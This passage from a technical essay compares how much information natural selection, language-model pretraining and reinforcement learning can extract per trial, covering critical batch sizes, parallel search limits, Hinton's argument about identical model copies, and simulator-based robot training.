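Worden replies that fitness doesn't add up in this way. How a protein folds depends on its whole sequence, so switching one DNA letter after another couldn't steadily improve it. In a chain of chemical reactions, each step needs a working enzyme, so the enzymes' contributions multiply. In an eye or a brain, one wrong detail can make the whole organ useless. He adds that bad variants vastly outnumber good ones, and a species needs many generations to come across a good one. He also objects that MacKay never properly defined the information he was counting.

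I find these objections uneven, so it helps to separate them.

MacKay's model gives much the same result if fitness factors are multiplied instead of added, as long as none is zero, which weakens the argument from multiplication. The model keeps the higher-ranking half of the population, and a product of positive factors ranks individuals in the same order as the sum of their logarithms. But zeros are a real problem, because if nine parts of an organ are useless without the tenth, selection cannot favor them until all ten are in place.

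Worden also argues that sex can't make a variant spread faster once it exists. He imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. It evolves in ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%. About one individual in 16 has the right four bits by chance, and with a 2% advantage, they take about 130 generations to spread to half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, which is 0.03 bits per generation. This calculation is right if the stages depend on each other. If they were independent, recombination would let the ten improvements spread at the same time, and all ten could take closer to 130 generations.

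Yudkowsky came across the same effect by accident. In his post, he also argued that copying errors limit how much information a genome can keep. With one error per 1e8 DNA letters and one bit of selection per generation, he calculated that humans could maintain at most 1e8 meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes. He wrote a simulation to confirm this, but it gave a different answer. In it, each pair had four children and the better half of the population survived. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a population can maintain grows with the inverse square of the error rate. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution* explains why. If genomes carry $M$ harmful mutations on average and mating is random, the better and worse halves of the population differ by about $\sqrt{M}$ mutations, so each round of selection can remove about that many. Yudkowsky withdrew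 the 25-megabyte figure, but he still thought that about one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution, since nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation.

### A limit that grows with the population

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit that accounts for both sets of results. They define information as the difference that selection makes to the outcome. Evolution involves a lot of chance, so they compare the probabilities of the states a population might end up in with selection and without it. If selection reliably fixes $m$ particular DNA letters that would otherwise be random, the genome has gained $2m$ bits, because each letter is one of four. Their limit on the gain in one generation is

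$$\Delta D \le kN\langle C\rangle$$

Here $D$ is the information in bits and $N$ is the population size. The number $k$ is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents of each child. $C$ is the cost of selection, which measures how unequally individuals reproduce, and the angle brackets mean its expected value. To calculate it, let $x_g$ be the fraction of the population with genotype $g$, and let $\hat{w}_g$ be that genotype's fitness divided by the population average:

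$$C = \sum_g x_g\,\hat{w}_g \log_2 \hat{w}_g$$

If half of the population has no offspring and the other half has twice the average, $C$ is exactly one bit. If half has 10% more than the average and half has 10% less, $C$ is 0.007 bits. The older limits in effect cap a population's gain at $C$ bits per generation, and the new limit is $kN$ times higher.

For an asexual population of 10,000 with $\langle C\rangle = 0.01$, it allows

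$$1 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 100\ \text{bits per generation}$$

A cost of 0.01 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12% in expected offspring, which is fairly mild selection. The 100 bits come from 10,000 lives, so each life contributes at most a hundredth of a bit.

Populations get near this limit only when selection on each part of the genome is weak. Suppose one individual in 10,000 has a useful mutation. By chance alone, its descendants would take over the population with probability 1 in 10,000, so making the takeover certain is worth $\log_2 10{,}000$, or 13.3 bits. Very strong selection could do this in one generation by letting only that individual reproduce. The cost $C$ would also be 13.3, so the population would gain one bit per unit of $C$, the most the older limits allow. The new limit would allow 133,000 bits because it counts selection's effect on each of the 10,000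 births, even though together those births determined only whether this one mutation would take over.

Weak selection wastes much less, but it does very little at any single position. Doubling the mutation's chance of taking over, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, adds only about 0.00006 bits of information. Weak selection becomes useful when it acts on thousands of positions at once and recombination lets them vary independently. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 positions each, where every good variant raised fitness by 1%. Selection amounting to only 0.0012 bits per generation maintained 88 bits of information against mutation, less than a tenth of a bit per position. In a similar simulation without recombination, the population maintained less information for any given amount of selection.

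The limit that matters in practice therefore depends on the trait. MacKay's assumption is a reasonable approximation for the many traits that depend on a large number of genes with small effects. Worden's figure is probably closer for new structures whose parts work only in combination. Under the older limits, running more trials in parallel with a larger population does not speed up learning, whereas the new limit rises in proportion to the number of individuals.

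### The human line since the chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor roughly 6.5 million years ago, or 260,000 generations at 25 years each. If selection adds one bit per generation, it has added 260,000 bits, or about 32 kilobytes, to the human line since then. That total includes all the changes it made to the brain, hips, skin and immune system.

| Assumption | Bits per generation | Total |
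|---|---|---|
| Kimura's substitutional load of 0.199 | 0.29 | 9 kilobytes |
| Four children per pair, perfect selection | 1 | 32 kilobytes |
| Eight children per pair, perfect selection | 2 | 65 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues' limit, with $k=2$, $N=10{,}000$ and $\langle C\rangle=0.01$ | 200 | 6.5 megabytes |

Generations of 20 years, at one bit each, would also raise the total, but only to 41 kilobytes. Weak selection on many genes at once makes by far the largest difference. Hledík and colleagues calculate that a population of 10,000, with a cost of 0.03 instead of 0.01, could accumulate information equal to 10% of the human genome in a million generations. They doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and some probably changed direction, undoing earlier progress. The true figure for the human line is very likely below 6.5 megabytes, but it could be above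 32 kilobytes.

Worden uses his limit to argue that human brains contain little new design. If brains gained a tenth of a bit per generation over the 100 million generations since they first appeared, their design would contain at most 10 million bits. Human brains expanded rapidly only in the last two million years, or about 80,000 generations. At the same rate, that would add 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. He concludes that the human brain is mostly a larger version of other primates' brains, with more circuits of the same kinds. The conclusion is plausible, but the exact figure depends on the one-bit limit and on his illustrative guess about the brain's share of it.

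### Tokens and rollouts

In pretraining, a language model predicts each next token, and the text supplies the correct one. If the model gave that token a probability of $p$, the surprise is $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the pretraining loss for that token.

A rollout scored only as a pass or a fail reveals less. If the model passes with probability $p$, the average information in the result is at most

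$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Probability of a correct answer | Bits from seeing the correct answer | Bits from a pass or fail, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |

The worse the model is at a task, the more it could learn from seeing the answer and the less it learns from being told that it failed. A long rollout also uses far more computation than a single token.

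Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, quantified the difference in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A model with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens can learn at most about 16 bits from each token. Accounting for how common each token is lowers this to about 11 bits, and for most of pretraining the figure is about three. As a check, Ord estimated that GPT-4 has about 1e12 parameters, which take up 3e13 bits of storage, and that it trained on about 1e13 tokens, which leaves room for three bits per token. The match is only weak support, because a parameter stored in 32 bits need not hold 32 bits of useful knowledge.

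For RL, he used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as his example. Its first version wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version wrote 23,000. At one bit per rollout, that is less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. He guessed that OpenAI's o3 model had to output about a million tokens on software tasks that take people an hour or two, so a pass or fail would give less than one bit per million tokens. He estimated that moving from pretraining to RL reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

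GPT-4's training took 2.1e25 FLOP, or about 2e12 per token if Ord's token count is right. For a rough comparison with evolution, ten thousand human brains running at 1e15 FLOP/s for 25 years do about 8e27 FLOP, as much as 16 training runs the size of Grok 4's.

| Source of information | Computation per bit, at best |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, 3 bits per token | 7e11 FLOP |
| RL, 10,000 tokens per bit | 2e16 FLOP |
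| RL, 1,000,000 tokens per bit | 2e18 FLOP |
| A generation of 10,000 people, 200 bits | 4e25 FLOP |
| A generation of 10,000 people, 1 bit | 8e27 FLOP |

By this measure, even RL on very long tasks uses millions of times less computation per bit learned than human evolution did. The last two rows depend on the very uncertain estimate of the brain's computing speed.

When pass rates are low, RL gets less information from each rollout than Ord's figures suggest, because a rollout provides one bit only when the model passes half the time. Suppose a model starts with a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 and every tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of computation. It would spend most of its training at pass rates where a result provides less than a tenth of a bit. Its updates would also be erratic, since many batches would contain no successes and a batch with a lucky success could change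 the model abruptly. Developers therefore try to keep pass rates in a useful range by starting with easier tasks. Self-play keeps them in that range automatically, because a program playing against an equally good copy of itself wins about half the time.

A model can get more from each rollout if a grader gives partial credit, or if a second network estimates partway through whether the attempt is going well. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in principle carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. He also stresses that all of these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less in either kind of training.

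### Why a few bits can be enough

In practice, RL often works much better than one would expect from these numbers. Language models can improve noticeably in as few as ten RL updates, while ten updates of pretraining achieve almost nothing. In a few hundred or a few thousand RL updates, they can go from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance. Comparing by number of updates makes RL look somewhat better than it is, because one RL update can use thousands of long rollouts, but the gains still need an explanation.

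The likely explanation is that the few bits are relevant to the task. Most of the information in ordinary text has no bearing on whether a model can fix a bug or prove a theorem. Some of it can't be learned as a general rule. Nobody can predict the next word after "Bob's favourite colour is" without knowing Bob, yet pretraining still adjusts the weights towards whatever word the writer used. A pass or fail contains little information, but nearly all of it is relevant because the result depends only on whether the model did the job.

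Supporters of this explanation point out that training a model to predict its own successful rollouts token by token usually works less well than RL, even though it gives the model a loss on every token. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model wrote those tokens itself. The only outside information is which rollouts succeeded, and this method discards the failures, so a correct count of bits gives no reason to expect it to beat RL.

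A better reason to accept the explanation is that choosing among existing abilities takes very little information. If a model already uses the right approach in one rollout out of a hundred, selecting that approach takes 6.6 bits. Doing this for a thousand kinds of problem takes 6,600 bits, less than a kilobyte. By comparison, GPT-4's pretraining supplied up to about four terabytes, at three bits per token.

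The same reasoning implies that RL could not realistically teach a model language from scratch, and people who defend RL on these grounds concede this. An untrained network picking among 100,000 tokens would get a particular two-token answer right once in ten billion attempts. RL needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and pretraining has to supply it. Developers often add a stage between the two, sometimes called mid-training, in which the model trains on examples similar to the later RL tasks. Worden similarly thinks that the human brain came from a small amount of new information adapting a primate brain that already had most of what it needed.

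Ord's essay also tries to explain why RL succeeds despite getting so little information. He suggests that RL develops deep skill in a few areas, whereas pretraining covers nearly everything people have written about. Before language models, RL had produced a program that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses. RL's defenders largely agree with him that its gains are deep but narrow.

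They disagree more about what this means for the future. In a later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord found from OpenAI's published training curves that raising a model's score on a mathematics competition from 20% to 80% took about 10,000 times as much RL computation. Letting the model think for 100 times as long had the same effect. He combined this with other estimates to calculate that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need about a million times as much RL computation. This fits the idea that RL gets little information from each trial, but the estimate extrapolates from a handful of curves, and changes in tasks or methods could alter the slope.

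Children are harder to place in this comparison because a child rarely learns only whether an attempt succeeded. A toddler who falls over also feels which way she tipped, sees what her foot caught on and hears what her parents say. Similarly, an adult whose business fails gets at most one bit of information from the failure itself, but learns much more from several years of running the business. There is no agreed way to measure how much of this a person retains.

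### Scores and directions

The number of bits in a result also doesn't measure how easily a learner can use them. The one-weight network in the first section had a weight of 1 and a squared error of 16. A learner given only the error can't tell whether to raise or lower the weight until it tries another value, such as 1.1, which reduces the error to 14.4. The gradient at the original weight is −16, and its negative sign shows without a second trial that raising the weight slightly will reduce the error.

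With one weight, calculating the gradient saves a single trial. With $n$ weights, testing each one separately takes $n$ extra trials, which would be about 375 billion for K2-Horizon's largest model. Calculating the gradient takes only about three times as much computation as running the network once, however many weights it has, because the calculation works backwards from the error and reuses the intermediate results. The gradient combines the error with exact knowledge of how the network produced its output, but contains no extra information about the world. Natural selection works without any such knowledge of how a genome produced an animal.

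A learner without gradients can do better than testing weights one at a time. It can change all of them at once in a random direction, see how much the score changes, and move in proportion. On average this points the right way, but most of each step is noise, so the steps have to be small. If the loss curves equally in every direction and the learner averages $m$ random trials before each update, its expected progress as a fraction of a true gradient step is

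$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

With a million weights, one trial per update gives about a millionth of the progress, and a million trials give about half. Far fewer trials can be enough if the loss curves strongly in only a few directions, because what matters then is closer to the number of those directions than to the number of weights. This is why score-only methods can sometimes work on very large networks.

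RL on language models falls between the two. Each rollout's score is a single number, but the training algorithm can calculate exactly how to change every weight to make that rollout more or less likely. It can't calculate which of the rollout's 10,000 tokens affected the score, so it rewards useful and irrelevant steps together and needs many rollouts to average out the error.

Recombination gives evolution a crude substitute for a gradient. Sex keeps reshuffling genes, so each variant appears alongside many different combinations of other variants, and the average success of its carriers reflects its own effect. When selection is weak, thousands of variants therefore become more common or rarer at the same time, each roughly in proportion to its average effect on fitness. This works only for variants that already exist, and in a population of $N$, chance outweighs advantages much smaller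 than about $1/N$.

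## What running many trials at once can speed up

The weight updates in training a network have to happen in order, because each one builds on the last. Developers still spread a single training run over tens of thousands of chips, mostly by dividing the work within each update.

### How copies of a model learn together

Data parallelism is the simplest way to divide the work of an update among several machines. Each machine holds a copy of the model with the same weights and calculates a gradient from different examples. The machines then average their gradients and apply the same step to every copy, so the copies stay identical.

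The one-weight network from the first section has a weight of 1, so it outputs 2 when the input is 2. Suppose four copies each receive one noisy measurement of the right answer, and the measurements are 4, 5, 6 and 7. Their gradients are −8, −12, −16 and −20, which average −14. With a step size of 0.05, this average raises the weight in all four copies to 1.7. One machine that processed all four measurements before updating would reach the same weight. The four copies do the same total computation but finish in about a quarter of the time.

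Averaging helps because the gradient from a few examples is only an estimate of the gradient over all the data. A batch four times as large halves the typical error. With a more reliable estimate, a developer can use longer steps and needs fewer of them. Once the estimate is nearly exact, extra examples hardly change it, so adding machines to process them barely speeds up training.

### The critical batch size

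McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where this point comes. They approximated the loss near the current weights by a quadratic curve. A step of size $\epsilon$ then lowers the loss, on average, by

$$\epsilon a - \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\left(b + \frac{c}{B}\right)$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, $a$ is the squared length of the true gradient, $b$ measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction, and $c$ measures the damage from noise in a single example. The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, and larger batches reduce only the part that comes from noise. The best step size is $a/(b + c/B)$, which gives an improvement of

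$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}, \qquad \Delta L_{\max} = \frac{a^2}{2b}, \qquad B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{c}{b}$$

If each update makes half as much progress, the run needs twice as many. So if the noise stays at a typical level throughout the run, which makes the critical batch size $B_{\text{crit}}$ roughly equal to $B_{\text{noise}}$, the number of serial steps is

$$S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right)$$

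The amount of data is the batch size times the number of steps:

$$E = BS = E_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right), \qquad E_{\min} = S_{\min}B_{\text{crit}}$$

$S_{\min}$ is the number of steps a run would take with unlimited data in every batch, and $E_{\min}$ is the amount of data it would use with very small batches.

| Batch size | Serial steps | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × critical | 11 × minimum | 1.1 × minimum |
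| critical | 2 × minimum | 2 × minimum |
| 10 × critical | 1.1 × minimum | 11 × minimum |
| 100 × critical | 1.01 × minimum | 101 × minimum |

Increasing the batch from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of steps by a factor of 5.5 and uses 1.8 times as much data. The next tenfold increase cuts the steps by a factor of only 1.8 and uses 5.5 times as much data. A developer already at the critical size would still need at least half as many steps as before, no matter how many machines it added.

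McCandlish and colleagues admit that the derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions", so the experiments matter more. They trained networks to recognise images, predict text and play video games, trying many batch sizes for most tasks and tuning the learning rate separately for each size. The trade-off curve fitted most of the results well. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 images, for a network that compresses pictures of house numbers, to at least 10 million observations, for five-a-side games of Dota 2. The Dota figure is a lower bound because they could not do the full set of runs. Critical batch sizes also tend to grow by a factor of ten or more during training, because the gradient shrinks as the network improves while the noise stays about the same.

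### How far language models can go

For language models, the critical batch size depends much more on the amount of training text than on the size of the model. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text. They set the threshold at the batch size at which reaching the same loss takes 20% more data than with smaller, efficient batches. This threshold is about a fifth of $B_{\text{crit}}$ in the formula above.

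When the researchers increased the model and the text together, the critical batch size grew as the 0.47th power of model size, from about 750 to 2,600 passages of 512 tokens. When they kept the amount of text fixed, the exponent was only 0.087, so a model 14 times as large had a critical batch size about a quarter larger. A developer who trains a bigger model on ten times as much text can therefore use batches about three times as large, but still needs over three times as many updates. Extrapolating this trend to the 33 trillion tokens of DeepSeek-V4 gives batches of about 40 million tokens. DeepSeek used up to 94.4 million, which is fairly close for an extrapolation from models trained on a thousandth as much text.

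Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured how the critical batch size changes during training. They took saved versions of two open models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, and trained each for another two billion tokens with several batch sizes. They defined the critical size as the largest batch that kept the final loss within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. For both models, this size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens. They then trained the smaller model again, starting with small batches and doubling the batch size twice. This run needed 43% fewer updates than the original run and reached a slightly lower loss.

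They also measured the gradient noise, which should predict the critical size according to the derivation, but the predictions were several orders of magnitude too low. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. The noise formula is therefore a poor guide for these models. The evidence for diminishing returns is stronger, since both groups measured them directly in training runs.

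Reinforcement learning has another serial bottleneck, because a model can't write a token until it has written the one before. A batch isn't complete until its slowest rollout finishes, however many run in parallel. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 30 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with eight attempts at each problem. They kept the hardware fixed and recorded what it took to reach 77% accuracy.

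| Problems per update | Updates | Attempts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 1,024 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |

The counts are approximate because accuracy was checked only at intervals. Up to 1,024 problems per batch, the number of updates needed fell almost in proportion to the increase in batch size. The run took only 29% less time because the same chips still had to generate the same number of attempts, and the saving came from keeping those chips busier. More chips could have cut the time further. Beyond 1,024 problems, the number of updates kept falling, but the model needed 1.6 times as many attempts.

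Many developers make several updates from each set of rollouts, which seems to leave less room for parallelism. In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) made eight updates per set with a much smaller model. At a low learning rate, reaching the same accuracy took 1.4 times as many rollouts in total with sets of 4,096 as with sets of 512. At a rate ten times higher, it took 2.3 times as many, and the implied critical size fell from about 9,000 rollouts to 2,000. Larger sets also did not postpone the collapse that occurred when training lacked a common safeguard, a limit on how far each set can move the model. Training collapsed after 30,000 to 50,000 rollouts, whether the model had made about 650 updates by then or fewer than 80. These results come from one or two runs per setting, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere.

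### The shortest possible update

If batches can't grow fast enough, the alternative is to make each update quicker. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculated how much computation could fit into a three-month run on the hardware of the time. Above about 1e28 FLOP, or 20 times the computation used to train Grok 4, chips start to spend much of their time waiting for data. Most of the work in training is multiplying large grids of numbers. Halving the sides of the grids that a chip handles cuts its arithmetic to an eighth but the data it has to move only to a quarter, so when training is spread over enough chips, the work becomes mostly data movement.

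More chips can still speed up such a run, at growing expense, up to an absolute limit of about 1e31 FLOP. A network processes its layers in order, forwards to produce an output and then backwards to calculate the gradient. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed 100 blocks of layers, four multiplications per block and at least 9 microseconds for each multiplication. An update then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so at most about 2.2 billion updates fit into three months. With four million tokens per update, the model could read 8.6e15 tokens. Training a suitably sized model (one parameter for every 20 tokens) on that much text would take about 2e31 FLOP.

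The limit rises with the square of the batch size, and a batch size of four million tokens now looks low. DeepSeek's batches were 24 times as large, which would raise the limit more than 500-fold if nothing else changed. Models that use only some of their weights for each token would gain less.

By the same formula, a run of 1e41 FLOP, the evolution anchor, would take at least about 16,000 years with batches of four million tokens, or 700 years with DeepSeek's batch size, even with unlimited chips. These figures are only illustrations, because a run that large would probably have a much bigger critical batch size. But they show that a calculation can be far faster than evolution and still too slow to be useful.

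### Why a larger population stops helping

Natural selection also acts on thousands of genetic variants in a population at once, but generations still come one after another, and a variant that starts out as the same share of a larger population spreads no faster.

A larger population does find rare mutations sooner. Suppose a useful mutation occurs once in 1e8 births and gives a 1% advantage. Most new mutations die out by chance, even useful ones, and this one has about a 2% chance of surviving. A standard approximation gives the following times, in generations:

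| Population | Wait for a mutation that survives | Spread to half the population | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 500 | 500,000 |
| 10 million | 500 | 1,200 | 1,700 |
| 10 billion | less than 1 | 1,300 | 1,300 |

The first thousandfold increase makes this improvement arrive about 300 times sooner, but the second cuts the remaining time by only a quarter. A very large population can still do better overall by improving many genes at once. This is why the limit on genetic information that Hledík and colleagues proved rises with population size.

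Computer scientists have proved similar results for evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that search for solutions by mutation and selection. *Unbiased black-box complexity of parallel search* (Badkobeh, Lehre and Sudholt, 2014) introduced the model, and *Parallel Black-Box Complexity with Tail Bounds* (Lehre and Sudholt, 2019) extended it. In this model, the program can use only the scores of the candidates it has already tried. Each round, it creates $\lambda$ new candidates, each by mutating one earlier candidate, and it can't use their scores until the round ends. Up to a value of $\lambda$ called the cut-off point, doubling $\lambda$ halves the number of rounds and leaves the total number of candidates about the same, but beyond that point the total starts to rise.

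The cut-off point depends heavily on the problem. In one test problem, LeadingOnes, a candidate is a string of $n$ zeros and ones, and its score is the number of ones before the first zero. The string 1110111 scores 3, and flipping the fourth digit is the only single change that raises its score. A random flip has a one in $n$ chance of hitting the right digit, so finding the next improvement takes about $n$ attempts, and the cut-off point is of order $n$. Another test problem, OneMax, counts all the ones in the string. At the start, about half of all flips help, so a few candidates per round are enough to find an improvement, and the best of $\lambda$ candidates gains only about $\log\lambda$ digits. The cut-off point for OneMax is of order $\log n \times \log\log n$. For strings of 10,000 digits, ignoring constant factors, the cut-off is about 20 candidates per round for OneMax and 10,000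 for LeadingOnes.

Parallel search is therefore most useful when improvements are rare. McCandlish and colleagues expected a similar pattern in gradient-based training, with harder tasks having a larger critical batch size, the point beyond which bigger batches speed up training much less.

Lehre and Sudholt also proved that any program of this kind almost certainly needs at least $n/(60\ln\lambda)$ rounds to find a particular string. For 100 million digits and ten billion candidates per round, the minimum is about 72,000 rounds. Squaring the number of candidates per round, to 1e20, only halves this minimum. But the proof covers mutation alone, and with recombination, as in MacKay's model, a genome of the same length would take only about 25,000 generations in a large enough population.

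### Many attempts at the same problem

Sometimes trials really are independent, as when a language model makes many attempts at one problem and a checker picks out any that are correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

which is about 63% after $1/p$ attempts and 95% after three times as many. All the attempts can run at once, and with enough machines they take no longer than a single one.

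How much this can achieve depends on $p$. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, at about two operations per parameter for each token. Each attempt then takes 2e15 FLOP. If one attempt in a million succeeds, the expected compute for a success is 2e21 FLOP, a tiny fraction of what it took to train the model. If one in 1e30 succeeds, the expected compute is 2e45 FLOP, which is 20,000 times the evolution anchor and more than any plausible number of machines could supply.

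A search can overcome such odds only if it gets some sign of progress. A lock with thirty dials of ten digits each has 1e30 combinations, and a burglar who learns only whether the lock opens will almost certainly never get in. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, he needs at most 300 tries. Suppose each dial clicks only after the one before it is right. Ten burglars with identical locks could then each try a different digit, share the result, and finish in thirty rounds, but an eleventh burglar would not speed them up. Evolution and gradient descent can both find things that blind guessing never would, because they build on partial successes, but this means that each step has to wait for the one before it.

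Researchers disagree about whether RL on language models works like the clicking lock or only makes a model better at finding what it could already reach by guessing. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They gave each model a set number of attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

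Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it solves when given many attempts. Suppose the original model solves problem A in 50% of its attempts and problem B in 5%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. The average success rate rises from 27.5% to about 48%. With 128 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, but the trained model has only a 12% chance of solving B. Training has shifted the model toward approaches that usually work, so it rarely uses some that worked occasionally.

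Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether the original models had used valid reasoning on the hardest problems they solved or had only guessed the final answers. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems from a school-level set. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

The most direct challenge to their conclusion is *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026), which argues that reinforcement learning (RL) can extend a model's reasoning ability when training follows a curriculum, typically from easier problems to harder ones. This could work in stages. If practice on easy problems raises the success rate on medium ones from one in a million to one in a hundred, RL has successes to reinforce, and practice on the medium problems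 can then do the same for the hard ones. Each stage selects from what the model can already do, but by the last stage the model may find solutions far beyond what the original model would find in any realistic number of attempts.

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that older RL systems discovered new strategies in games such as Go, and they suggest that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might let language models do so too. They also note that with enough attempts, even random tokens would spell out a correct solution, so a trained model can only be said to go beyond its base model at a realistic number of attempts. Their experiments are good evidence that the RL methods of early 2025 mostly raised the probability of solutions the base model could already produce, but much weaker evidence about RL in general. Whether RL can go further probably depends on whether the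 tasks provide intermediate successes.

### Hinton's argument about identical copies

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, has argued in talks since 2023 that digital minds can share what they learn better than people can. Thousands of copies of one model can each learn from different data, then average their gradients or weights so that every copy benefits from what the others saw. People can't do this because each brain is wired differently, and the strengths of one person's synapses would be useless in another's brain. Instead, a teacher has to put knowledge into words, and the student has to work out how to change his own brain to match.

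The mechanism is data parallelism, so it certainly works, and inside a data centre the communication takes little time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that each copy has to receive only about two numbers per weight for every update, however many copies take part. For a model the size of K2-Horizon's largest, that is 750 billion numbers. At the network speed they list for servers with Nvidia's H100 chips, a copy spread over 16 servers could receive them in about a quarter of a second.

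Most of those numbers carry very little new information, though. If a batch contains 94.4 million tokens and each provides three bits, the copies together learn at most 280 million bits from it, but each copy receives about 12 trillion. Comparing the size of the weights with the length of a sentence therefore exaggerates the advantage by a factor of tens of thousands. Even so, a 30-token sentence carries about 90 bits at the same rate, so one update could share as much as three million sentences, which no group of people can match.

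The critical batch size limits how much the copies gain from sharing. Ten thousand copies that average their gradients learn exactly what one copy would learn from a batch ten thousand times as large. This saves a lot of time until the combined batch reaches the critical size. Beyond that, the copies mostly learn the same thing, like the extra candidates in OneMax. Sharing also doesn't reduce the total experience the model needs.

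The copies also need to stay similar. Averaging two networks that learned from different random starting points usually produces a useless network, because weights in the same position serve different functions. The K2 Team merged five specialists after training them separately for days, but all five had started from the same model. Copies that a company has released to the public have stopped learning, so there is nothing to pool unless the company collects their conversations and trains the model again.

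Hinton's comparison leaves out that language can pass on a solution the learner would almost never find alone, and models can benefit from this too. Yue and colleagues found that a model could learn to solve new kinds of problem by training on solutions written by a stronger model, while RL on its own attempts did not teach it to do this. Identical copies start with the same abilities, so if one has a 1 in 1e30 chance of finding a solution, the others do too, whereas a teacher who already knows the solution can write it down in a page.

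## Practice in simulators and in the physical world

Copies of a model can pool their experience only if each copy has somewhere to get it. A simulator is a program that calculates how a game or a physical scene responds to each action. It lets developers run many copies of the scene at once and choose how fast each one runs:

$$\text{practice per day} = \text{number of copies} \times \text{speed relative to real time}$$

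Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give enough detail to work through a case. They used a single graphics card to train a four-legged robot, ANYmal, to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles. Between weight updates, each of 4,096 simulated robots took 24 steps of 0.02 seconds, and the run had 1,500 updates:

$$4{,}096 \times 24 \times 0.02\ \text{s} \times 1{,}500 \approx 2.9\ \text{million seconds} \approx 34\ \text{days}$$

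The run took just under 20 minutes, so practice accumulated about 2,500 times as fast as it would on one real robot. All of that gain came from running 4,096 simulated robots in parallel. Each ran at only about 0.6 times real speed, completing 12 minutes of practice, because they all shared one card.

Adding robots stopped helping at about this point. With a fixed batch size, more robots means fewer consecutive steps for each. Below about 25 steps, or half a second, the algorithm learned poorly because the sequences were too short to capture what an action led to. Larger batches allow more robots but take longer to process, and beyond about 4,000 robots, each extra one added less to the card's total simulation speed.

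Thirty-four days is about 820 hours. A toddler practising six hours a day would need four and a half months to get that much practice, so the robot's advantage over a child may be almost entirely in wall-clock time. The robot's task was also easier, because the researchers gave it readings of its joints and its own speed, a map of the ground and a reward with nine hand-written terms, and it learned only to walk in the direction and at the speed it was told.

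### Centuries of games

Game-playing programs have had far more practice than ANYmal.

| System | Training time | Practice | Multiple of real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal (walking) | 20 minutes | 34 days | 2,500 |
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3 days | 9 years | 1,100 |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | 44 days | 200 years | 1,700 |
| OpenAI Five (Dota 2) | 180 days | 45,000 years | 91,000 |

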